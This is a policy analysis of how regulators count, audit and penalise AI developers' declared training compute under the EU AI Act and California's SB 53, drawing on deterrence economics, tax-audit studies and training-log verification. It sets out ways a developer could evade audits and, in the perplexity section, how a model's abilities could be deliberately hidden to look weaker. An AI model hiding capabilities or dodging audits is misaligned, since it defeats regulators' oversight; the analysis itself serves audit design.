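The declared figure excludes compute spent on failed experiments if people merely learned from them. This rule fits poorly with the one on discarded samples. A company that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100, but if it keeps none, it can call the batch a failed experiment and count nothing. If it generates ten batches and keeps one, it could describe them as one project and count all ten, or as ten experiments and count only the one it kept.

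Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, adds to the total when the model's own developer does it, even after release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the second company can calculate it only if it knows the original developer's figure.

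A model can also have two different figures under the same guidelines. To decide whether a model without systemic risk is a general-purpose model, the developer counts only the compute that directly updated its parameters. To decide whether it poses systemic risk, the developer counts the wider cumulative total, including compute for synthetic data. If a model's technical file lists 9.0 × 10^24, that figure may be correct under the narrow definition even though the cumulative total is above 10^25, so the AI Office should always ask which definition the developer used.

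The permitted error is generous, since providers may use any method whose result is, in their best judgement, within 30% of the reported estimate. A company that reports 9.0 × 10^24 is therefore saying that the true total is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could belong to a model over the threshold. The Commission says a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, and a company that also had an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 would find it hard to deny that. A plainer rule would require notification whenever the top of the developer's own range exceeds the threshold.

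Providers make their estimate before the large pre-training run, so the figure they report to the Commission is a forecast, which can be honest and still turn out wrong. In its instructions on notification, the Commission doesn't ask for a final figure afterwards. Erben and colleagues propose three reports instead: one when the company commits its chips, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. Auditors need the later reports because they can't check the figure against training records until the training has happened.

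These rules appear to be unchanged since July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the same criteria as before. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) showed no newer version in May 2026.

California's SB 53 has a much shorter counting rule. It adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and does not mention synthetic data. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models may still exceed the Californian threshold, because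 a "single training run" may not include all the later work that the law counts.

### Broader and narrower rules

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count much more than the Commission does. Their main principle is that a developer should count all the compute it uses to develop a model, including abandoned branches and models it trained only as a step towards the final one. They would exempt open resources that the developer got free from others, and work that only reduces risks to society. They would accept reasonable estimates but require an itemised report that an auditor can check. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can replace machine-written data, which takes a lot of compute, with human-written data that costs more but takes none. Finally, they recommend that regulators update the standards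 regularly.

| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data that the developer discarded | Counts, unless the whole experiment failed | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if it came free from others |
| Training a private "teacher" model | Does not count | Counts |
| Another developer's open weights, used as a starting point | Counts | Does not count |
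| Failed experiments | Do not count if people only learned from them | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |
| Safety testing | Does not count | Does not count if it only reduces risk |

The most important choice is whether to count the teacher model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This can take much less compute than training the smaller model to the same standard from scratch. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train the student. Under the Commission's rule, the student's total is 5 × 10^24 plus the compute the teacher used to generate any private training text for it. If the company never puts the teacher on the market, it may never have to notify anyone of either model. Casper and colleagues would count both and get 5.5 × 10^25.

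Their example is weaker than the principle. They say that DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million for V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of R1, the teacher model. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, and later put the additional cost of training R1 at about $294,000. If the teacher behind V3 cost anything like that, including it would have changed the reported total only slightly.

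Casper and colleagues also propose a remedy for the publishing loophole. Regulators could make a developer count the compute behind a resource it openly released shortly before starting work on a model, say within six months. The Commission could adopt this rule for synthetic data without changing much else.

Counting everything is difficult because research often serves several models, and somebody has to decide which model's total should include it. Casper and colleagues accept that grey areas will remain and rely on the itemised reports to expose them. Erben and colleagues start with a narrower rule, which by default counts all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in a deployed model and allows specific exclusions under clear criteria. That total is easier to add up, but synthetic data and teacher models then need separate rules. Erben and colleagues also warn that every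 definition encourages developers to design their training around it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face much the same problem in deciding which compute a limit on AI progress should cover. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters, and they want rules that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. The second aim matters more for spot checks, because an auditor can work with a rule that counts too much, but not with one that lets two auditors reach different totals from the same file.

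### Telling an error from a false declaration

An auditor who finds a discrepancy should first recalculate the total from the developer's own inputs. This exposes slips such as counting the dataset once when the model trained on it 164 times. If the slip is obvious from the file and also appears in the developer's internal documents, it is probably an honest mistake.

If the arithmetic is right, the gap may come from how the developer read the rules. Suppose a training run crashes and the company resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, losing two days of work. The lost steps weren't an experiment, but the parameter updates they made aren't in the finished model. The company can defend leaving these steps out if it says so and treats its other models the same way. The regulator should decide whether such steps count, publish the answer and ask for a corrected figure.

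Other readings are not defensible. The Commission says that compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the data is discarded, so a company that left it out can't claim the rule was ambiguous. The company might still have misunderstood the rule, an honest mistake like that of a parent who leaves a toll tag set to 3+ after a family outing. To show that the declaration was knowingly false, the auditor needs evidence of what the staff believed at the time, such as an internal budget of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that the company declared at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

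The 30% margin does not protect a provider that believes one figure and declares a lower one, even if the two are only a third apart and an outsider might put the difference down to imprecision. The margin covers what a provider doesn't know, and this provider is not giving its best judgement. But a forecast that turns out 40% too low may be honest if the provider extended the run later.

Careless mistakes raise the declared total in some places and lower it in others. If every rounding, exclusion and assumed utilisation rate in a file lowers the total, the auditor has good reason to look harder, but not yet proof that the developer understated it deliberately.

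### Records to require with the figure

Besides the figure and the method behind it, the Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. Erben and colleagues would add the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. With the itemised report that Casper and colleagues want, a regulator could ask for the following:

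| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Both estimates, each with a low and a high value, and an explanation of any gap | See whether the range crosses the threshold |
| Chips by type, dates of use, number format, peak speed, and how the developer measured utilisation | Recalculate the hardware estimate, and check that it is independent of the other one |
| Total and active parameters, tokens processed including repeats, and length of text | Recalculate the model-based estimate |
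| Synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts: which model wrote them, how many tokens it wrote, how many the developer kept | Add the cost of the discarded text |
| Starting weights and teacher models | Find compute that the developer spent under another model's name |
| Every exclusion, with its size in FLOP and the rule the developer relies on | Separate a disputed reading from a concealed omission |
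| Earlier versions of the estimate, with dates | Compare what the company declared with what it expected |

The list of exclusions is the most important part of the declaration. A company that writes "we left out 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement-learning attempts" may be wrong to exclude them, but it has disclosed the omission, and the regulator can add the amount back. If the form requires a complete list, a company that leaves out the same work without listing it has made a false statement, however it interprets the counting rule.

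### Perplexity as another yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and does not require counting operations. At each token, the model gives a probability to the token that comes next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a body of OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the model was on average about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can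 understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his figures, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities, and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he thinks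 the risk of misaligned behaviour is greater.

Perplexity would be easier to check than training compute in one respect. An auditor with access to the model from before reinforcement learning could measure its perplexity again, which is closer to how an officer checks a toll-lane declaration by looking into the car. To check compute, the auditor has to reconstruct it from records and decide whether failed runs or teacher models count.

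But the auditor would need a shared test set that no developer had seen, which rules out OpenAI's internal code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove much of this dependence, but not the differences that come from training on different data.

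Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives no probability to a letter that occurs in the text. Auditors would easily spot that trick. To find subtler ones, they would have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Chip counts and hours of use, the core of a compute audit, would be of little help in finding these tricks.

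## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

Once a regulator can say which declarations are false, it has to make false ones unprofitable. It can check more declarations, check them better, or impose a larger penalty for each false one it finds. These options can partly substitute for one another, and a short economic argument shows how far.

### When a false declaration does not pay

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what an offence brings them against what they expect to lose by it. Suppose a false declaration gains a company an amount G. The regulator audits the declaration with probability a, an audit exposes a false declaration with probability d, and exposure costs the company F. On average, cheating brings in G − a × d × F, so it does not pay when:

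a × d × F > G

A regulator that audits half of all declarations and recognises half of the false ones it audits will catch one cheat in four. The penalty, F, must then be more than four times the gain. F covers everything the cheat loses, including any part of the gain that the regulator takes back.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, the taxpayer also chooses how much to hide. If the tax is 30 cents on the dollar and the penalty is 60 cents per hidden dollar, hiding the first dollar is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 50%. This threshold is the same for cautious and bold taxpayers, because hardly anyone worries about a one-dollar gamble, but cautious taxpayers who cheat hide less.

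The fine should grow with the amount of compute a company hides. If the fine is flat, a company that has decided to risk it faces no larger penalty for hiding ten times as much.

The condition assumes that the cheat knows the odds, cares only about the average financial outcome, and can pay the fine. A company with little cash may be unable to pay, and raising the fine above the value of its assets adds no deterrence. The condition also leaves out conscience, which makes people more honest than the formula predicts.

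The condition also assumes that honest companies are never punished. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest declaration with probability e, honest companies face an expected penalty too, and the condition becomes a × (d − e) × F > G. With d at 80% and e at 10%, deterrence is only as strong as it would be with a 70% detection rate and no wrongful penalties. Vague counting rules raise e, so they weaken deterrence even when auditors are diligent.

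Becker concluded that the cheapest policy is to audit rarely and fine heavily, because inspectors need salaries while a higher fine costs the state very little. Legislators seldom go that far, because a ruinous fine for a small offence seems unjust and courts are reluctant to impose it. The lower they set the maximum fine, the more often the regulator must audit.

### A $20 toll

A solo driver who sets the switch to 3+ avoids a $20 toll. If a patrol officer's citation costs $500, the chance of getting caught only has to exceed 20/500, or 4%, for cheating to lose money on average. On the 91 Express Lanes, getting caught costs only $25, made up of the $20 toll the driver already owed and a $5 correction fee, so the chance has to exceed 20/25, or 80%.

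| Chance of getting caught on one trip | Cost at which cheating on a $20 toll breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | $10,000 |
| 4% | $500 |
| 25% | $80 |
| 50% | $40 |
| 80% | $25 |

Patrols need large fines because officers can check only a small fraction of cars. In Los Angeles, with perhaps one stop for every 560 falsely declared trips, a fine would have had to exceed $11,000 to offset a $20 toll. Legislatures are unlikely to approve a fine that large for misstating the number of passengers.

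Cameras check every car at little extra cost, so the operator can charge less per offence. A wrong charge of $25 also does an honest driver far less harm than a wrong citation of $500. But a small fee deters cheating only if the camera catches most cheats. If it catches a quarter of them, the total charge must be above $80.

The toll is also the most a driver can gain by cheating. Someone who would pay no more than $10 to skip the queue gains only $10, because they would otherwise use the free lanes. A 40% chance of paying $25 is enough to deter that driver.

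Some drivers will cheat even when the odds are against them, because they don't know the odds. Suppose the chance of being stopped is 4% per trip and a commuter cheats on 20 trips in a month. The chance that the commuter is never stopped that month is 0.96^20, or 44%. Drivers who are never stopped have some reason to think that the patrols are a bluff. If the chance of being stopped were 80%, fewer than one in a hundred drivers could cheat on three trips without being stopped. Drivers learn the odds better from frequent small charges than from rare large ones, provided that they look at their statements.

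### What California can fine

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) shows that the current code has the same wording.

The penalty applies to four kinds of conduct: failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report a safety incident, breaking the company's own risk framework, and making a prohibited false statement. The ban on false statements covers those about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. A false compute total is not obviously about any of these. If a company told the press that a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train when it took 1.2 × 10^26, the Attorney General would have to show that the statement was about risk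 or compliance. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

That exemption does not cover missing documents, so a company above the threshold that publishes no transparency report has broken the law, whatever it believed about its total.

The act's penalty clause covers only developers with revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that trains a model above the threshold has duties under the act but faces no fine for ignoring them.

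Suppose a large developer gains $5 million by falsely declaring that a model is below the threshold. It saves staff time and outside testing, and it avoids publishing information useful to its competitors. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 500% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain, so no audit rate can deter this company through the fine alone.

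A court might count more than one violation. If the hidden model is the company's first above the threshold, the company may have failed to publish a framework and a transparency report, and to send the state four quarterly summaries of risk assessments. Six violations would raise the maximum penalty to $6 million, and an 83% chance of being caught would be just about enough to deter the company. Six is a high estimate, because the summaries cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, and the company could reply that it had made none.

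An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) shows that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At $10 million, the break-even chance would have been 50%. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run costing $100 million, those caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have required annual audits by independent assessors.

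A fine tied to compute is attractive because it grows with the size of the hidden run. But to set the fine, the court needs a reliable figure for the cost of the compute, and the company is in court because that figure is disputed.

### What the European Union can fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of up to €500 million, though the Commission can fine a company much less.

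A provider is liable if it acted intentionally or negligently. The article covers breaches of the Act's rules for these models, which would include failing to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP. It also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but in the same clause as requests for documents under Article 91, so a provider might argue that the clause applies only to information the Commission has requested. The Commission could then treat a false figure in a notification as a breach of the duty to notify.

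Providers send their compute figures to the Commission, so Article 101 applies to them. The AI Act also has a separate, lower penalty tier for false information, with a ceiling for companies of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a law firm's copy of the penalty rules, shows that this tier covers answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, which are organisations that certify products.

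The table takes the gain as 5 million in either currency and assumes the maximum fine.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of getting caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| SB 53, six violations | $6 million | 83% |
| AI Act, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | 33% |
| AI Act, turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | 8.3% |
| AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 0.83% |

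The European figures probably overstate the law's deterrent effect, because they assume the maximum fine. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also give the provider a hearing, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. If the company with a turnover of €2 billion expects to pay a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 8.3% to 83%.

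The gain might also be far more than €5 million. A company that believes secrecy will keep it three months ahead of its competitors might value that lead at €1 billion. Even the maximum fine on a company with a turnover of €20 billion would then be too small.

### Delay, reputation and personal liability

The Commission can fine a company and also keep its model off the market. If the model earns €2 million a day in profit, a week off the market costs the company €14 million, nearly three times the €5 million gain. The company loses that money immediately, whereas a court challenge may delay a fine for years.

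Delaying a release deters cheating only if honest companies don't face the same delay. If the regulator holds up every declared model for a week while it checks the figure, honest companies lose the €14 million too, and a company just above the threshold has a new reason to declare a figure just below it. The regulator should therefore let releases go ahead during routine audits and use its power to stop a release only if the audit finds a problem.

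The damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate. In the Californian example, if the chance of getting caught is 50% and the fine is $1 million, the company's other losses must exceed $9 million for honesty to pay. A large developer could easily lose that much if a few big customers left. But while customers are likely to leave over a proven lie, they are much less likely to leave over an argument about whether discarded synthetic data counts, so a company that can present its under-reporting as a disagreement about method keeps most of its reputation.

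Neither SB 53's penalty nor Article 101 makes executives personally liable for a false compute figure. A legislature could change that by requiring a named officer to sign the declaration. Since 2002, American securities law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for certifying one they know to be false. The $5 million gain would go to the company, but the executive would serve the prison sentence, so personal liability could deter where a capped fine fails. It could also make officers demand better records from their engineers before they sign. However, officers might become so cautious about unclear rules that they fill the declarations with legal qualifications.

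Employees can raise the chance of detection without any audit. SB 53 lets staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents report violations to the Attorney General and bans retaliation against them. That definition leaves out most of the engineers who would know how many chips a run used, though California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation. The EU has also opened a confidential reporting channel, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

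### Random audits and threatening letters in Denmark

Good experimental evidence that people respond to audits comes from income tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited, however suspicious their returns looked. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, threatening some with a certain audit and others with a 50% chance of one.

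The authority chose whom to audit at random, so the first year's results measure how much Danes evade in general, except for evasion the auditors missed. In the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the authority, and 37% on income that only the taxpayer reported. The published version revised these numbers but kept the contrast. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, the overall rate was about 2%.

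Tax authorities audit few people and fine cheats modestly, so by Becker's reasoning most taxpayers should cheat, but most don't. Kleven and colleagues found more support for the explanation that most people can't cheat successfully than for the explanation that people are more honest than economists suppose. If an employee leaves out a salary, the tax return contradicts the employer's report, and the authority notices without sending an auditor. Deterrence therefore depends on the probability of detection for each line of the return, which for wages is close to 100% even when audits are rare.

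In the second year, people who had been audited declared more self-reported income than people who had not. The letters threatening an audit also raised declared income, and they raised it more when the threatened audit was certain than when it had a 50% chance of happening. Income reported by third parties hardly changed, because there was almost no evasion to correct. Higher tax rates, which raise the gain from cheating, increased evasion only slightly.

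People might declare more after an audit because it frightened them, or because the auditor showed them how to fill in the form. A letter warning of an audit doesn't explain the tax rules, so its effect must come mainly from the perceived chance of an audit. A regulator that supervises few companies can announce in advance that it will audit every declaration, and then do so.

### American misreporting by type of income

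The US Internal Revenue Service finds the same pattern on a larger scale. The figures below are from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024). The rates come from audits for 2014–2016 and are shares of income, not of taxpayers. The dollar amounts are projections for 2022 that assume behaviour had not changed.

| Type of income | Who else reports it | Share misreported | Tax lost, 2022 |
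|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | The employer, who also withholds the tax | 1% | $9 billion |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and similar | The payer | 6% | $22 billion |
| Sole traders' profits, farm income, rents and similar | Almost nobody | 55% | $179 billion |

The IRS has not replaced these figures. Johnson, who used to run this research at the agency, criticises it in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* for holding back an update due in autumn 2025. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported on 17 November 2026 that the update had still not appeared.

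Training compute currently belongs in the bottom row, since no third party sends the regulator a second figure, as employers and banks do for income. But the 55% rate in that row is a poor estimate of how much compute developers hide, because a large training run involves many engineers and a very large electricity bill, while a plumber paid in cash can leave out a job that nobody else recorded. The IRS projects that corporations pay 87% of their income tax voluntarily and on time, compared with 80% for individuals, though it warns that its corporate data are incomplete. The types of income were also not assigned at random, so people who choose to run a cash business may differ from employees in more than their opportunities to underreport.

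Some of the misreporting is honest error. *TAX FRAUD* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts losses from fraud at $116–304 billion a year. The IRS estimated the full gap between tax owed and tax paid on time at $696 billion for 2022. The estimates cover different years and use different methods, but they suggest less than half of the gap is deliberate.

The Danish and American figures still show a regulator that people report somewhat more honestly when there are more audits, and much more honestly when a second source can confirm what they report. For compute, the second source could be a cloud company, a chip supplier or a power utility.

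### When the regulator can audit everyone

With only a few dozen developers to supervise, an AI regulator can audit every declaration. Staffing is tight but not hopeless. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 15 declared models, that is more than two people per model, although the unit has plenty of other work.

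A regulator can audit every developer and still examine only some of each one's training jobs. Suppose a company ran 200 jobs last year and auditors have time for 20. If the company slightly underreported 40 of the jobs, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it confined its cheating to a single job, the sample has only a 10% chance of including it. For that company, a in the formula is 10%, even though the regulator audits every developer.

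A single large hidden training run usually matters more than the average violation rate. A driver who cheats in a toll lane adds only one car, but one developer can hide most of the compute being used. Suppose 19 of 20 developers honestly declare 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and the other hides a run of 10^27. Only 5% of developers are in violation, but the hidden run accounts for 72% of all the compute. A regulator that reported only the average rate would greatly understate the problem.

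Auditors can correct for this by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs. If the suspect job used 30% of the company's chip-hours, ten chip-hours drawn at random will all miss it only 2.8% of the time. In practice, the auditors would examine the few largest jobs every year and draw the rest of their sample at random. The method works only if the list of chip-hours is complete, and a company hiding a run will try to keep it off the list.

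Auditors could also sample by time, picking certain weeks and asking the company to account for everything its chips did in them. A hidden run that lasts four weeks has about a 40% chance of overlapping with six weeks drawn at random from a year, and about a 66% chance with twelve. At 40%, if auditors always recognise the run in a week they check, the company's loss from being caught must be more than two and a half times its gain to deter the run.

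### Why predictable audits fail

The formula treats the audit probability as fixed, but regulators and companies respond to each other. Game theorists study this with inspection games. In the simplest, a company chooses whether to under-report, and a regulator chooses whether to audit without knowing the company's choice. Suppose that, in millions of euros, under-reporting gains the company 5 and the fine is 60. An audit costs the regulator 1 and detects a false figure half of the time. An undetected false figure does 50 of harm to the public. In each cell, the company's average result comes first.

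| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Company declares honestly | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Company under-reports | −25, −26 | 5, −50 |

Neither the regulator nor the company can settle on a fixed choice without giving the other a reason to change. If the regulator always audits, the company reports honestly, so the audits find nothing and the finance ministry questions the public expense. If the regulator stops, the company under-reports, and the regulator has to start auditing again.

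The only stable outcome is for the regulator and the company both to act unpredictably. The regulator audits with a probability of one in six, which leaves the company indifferent between honesty and cheating, because 5 = 1/6 × 1/2 × 60. The company cheats 4% of the time, which makes an audit just worth its cost. If the fine doubles, the regulator needs to audit only one time in twelve, which saves money, but the company still cheats 4% of the time.

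A regulator can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If the law fixes the rate slightly above one in six, and the budget covers it even in years when audits find nothing, then cheating is never worthwhile and the company stops. This is a good argument for writing the rate into the law, since a regulator free to cut audits after such a year will be tempted to do so.

Committing to an audit rate is different from publishing a timetable. Suppose the regulator audits each developer once a year and a hidden run takes three months. If the audit always comes in January and looks only at current work, a developer can start a hidden run in April with no chance of being caught, even though the regulator audits one quarter in four as announced. Highway patrols that check cars only at rush hour have a similar weakness.

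Picking the quarter at random gives limited protection, because a company that has been audited knows the auditors won't be back before the new year. It can wait for the visit and then safely start an undeclared run, provided the visit comes before the last quarter, as it does in three years out of four on average. To prevent this, the regulator would have to draw afresh each quarter, giving every company a 25% chance of an audit, including any it audited last month. Each company would then have a 32% chance (0.75^4) of going a whole year without an audit, and some would have two or three. With 20 developers, the total workload would stay fairly steady at about five audits a quarter.

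A cheaper solution is to audit past training logs, which has no equivalent in toll lanes because an officer can't inspect cars that have already gone. If the regulator waits until the year has ended and then randomly picks which quarter to audit, a company can't wait for the audit to pass before cheating, because every quarter is still open to inspection. Developers would have to keep complete logs for several years. SB 53 already requires them to keep the information they redact from their published documents for five years, and a legislature could apply the same period to training logs.

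## Checking a declared training run against the developer's logs

A toll-lane officer can check a declaration in seconds by looking into the car. An auditor checking a compute figure arrives after training ends and has to read records the developer made. Interpreting them takes specialists, probably weeks of work, and access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

The officer's check isn't perfect either. An officer may miss a child or a passenger behind dark glass. A driver who is pulled over may also quickly move the switch back to 1 and insist that it was there all along. That excuse shouldn't work, because the antenna read the setting as the car went past, and the driver can't change that reading.

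A toll lane's antenna records each driver's declaration as the car passes, so the driver can't change it later. A compute audit needs a similar way to keep the developer from altering its training logs. Auditors can then check that the logs agree with one another, recalculate the total compute, and re-run parts of the training to see whether the results match what the developer reported. Because the logs are preserved, a second auditor can repeat the checks.

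### Committing to the records during training

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A developer can therefore make what cryptographers call a commitment by sending the regulator the hash of each checkpoint as it saves the checkpoint. The regulator learns nothing about the model, but if the developer later hands over a different checkpoint, the hashes won't match.

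A long run produces thousands of files, so the developer can combine their hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one string covers all the files. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove later that a particular checkpoint was among the files. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, the scientist submits one such string after each pass through the data.

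The regulator should choose which parts of the run to check only after the developer has committed to all of it. Otherwise the developer would need honest records only for the parts it expected the regulator to check. *SciCheck* draws its sample using random numbers that don't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. *OVIG* (2026), in which a committee re-runs the sampled parts, also draws its sample after the commitment. Instead of using a blockchain, a regulator could roll dice in front of witnesses after receiving the developer's last hash.

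A developer can hash and commit to an invented log as easily as a real one, but it has to invent the log during training, before it knows what the auditors will ask. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that developers also commit to their data and settings at the start, when nobody can know which weights the run will produce. It isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during the run.

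### Making the records agree

The invented company from earlier trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, used 10,000 chips for 30 days, and declared 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If it processed 15 million tokens at each training step and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, its log should list a million steps, which the checkpoints divide into 1,000 segments of about 43 minutes each. Auditors can compare the checkpoint times with the records of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. They can also compare the list of data batches with the declared number of tokens.

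Checking the logs also means explaining the gap between the company's two estimates. At 40% utilisation, the declared training needed only 6.25 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours the company used. The other 950,000 were either waiting time or extra training that would put the model over the EU threshold.

The auditors can't settle this from the log, because the company also recorded the utilisation, but they might be able to by timing a re-run. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips should finish a segment in about 37 minutes, so if the auditors reach 40% on the same type of chip, the company has to explain why every segment took six minutes longer. The auditors would have to allow for the size of their cluster, since chips in a small cluster usually spend less time waiting for one another.

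The job records are also the only part of the log that covers work outside the sequence of checkpoints. If a company used another model to write training text and then discarded the text, no checkpoint would contain a trace of it, but the Commission's rules generally still count the compute. Auditors therefore have to add such jobs to the main run when they recalculate the total with the two estimation formulas. They can use power and cloud records, which come from outside the log, to check whether the job list is complete.

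### Re-running a segment

To re-run a segment, auditors load its first checkpoint, repeat the training steps with the same data and settings, and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Proof-of-Learning* for people who need to prove that they trained a model, for example after a theft. The verifier re-runs only the segments with the largest weight changes, because honest changes tend to be small and a forger's errors should be easier to spot in large ones. The researchers tested the method on two image-recognition networks, each trained on 50,000 tiny pictures.

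Even an honest re-run rarely gives identical weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from one run to the next.

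These differences build up during training. Jia and colleagues measured them as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller network, the difference was about 0.1% after one step and more than 95% after all 78,000, so a complete repeat of the training ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Comparing only the final weights would therefore be useless, even if a regulator could repeat the whole run. Auditors have to compare short segments and allow a tolerance.

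The tolerance is hard to set because honest developers fail if it is too tight, and forgery becomes easier if it is too loose. Shavit's paper and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) both cite later research that fooled the original method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists detecting code and data built to deceive a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

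Researchers have since shown that developers can eliminate the rounding differences if they prepare for it. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can replay any single step on an ordinary Nvidia chip, a PC processor or an Apple computer and get the same result to the last bit. They did this by fixing the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of the data, which slows the computation somewhat.

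Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, simplified the problem by requiring the same type of chip and the same software for the re-run. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all 2,100 steps they replayed matched exactly. But for a 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed order and the record-keeping slowed training by 13–50%, with the largest slowdowns on long texts.

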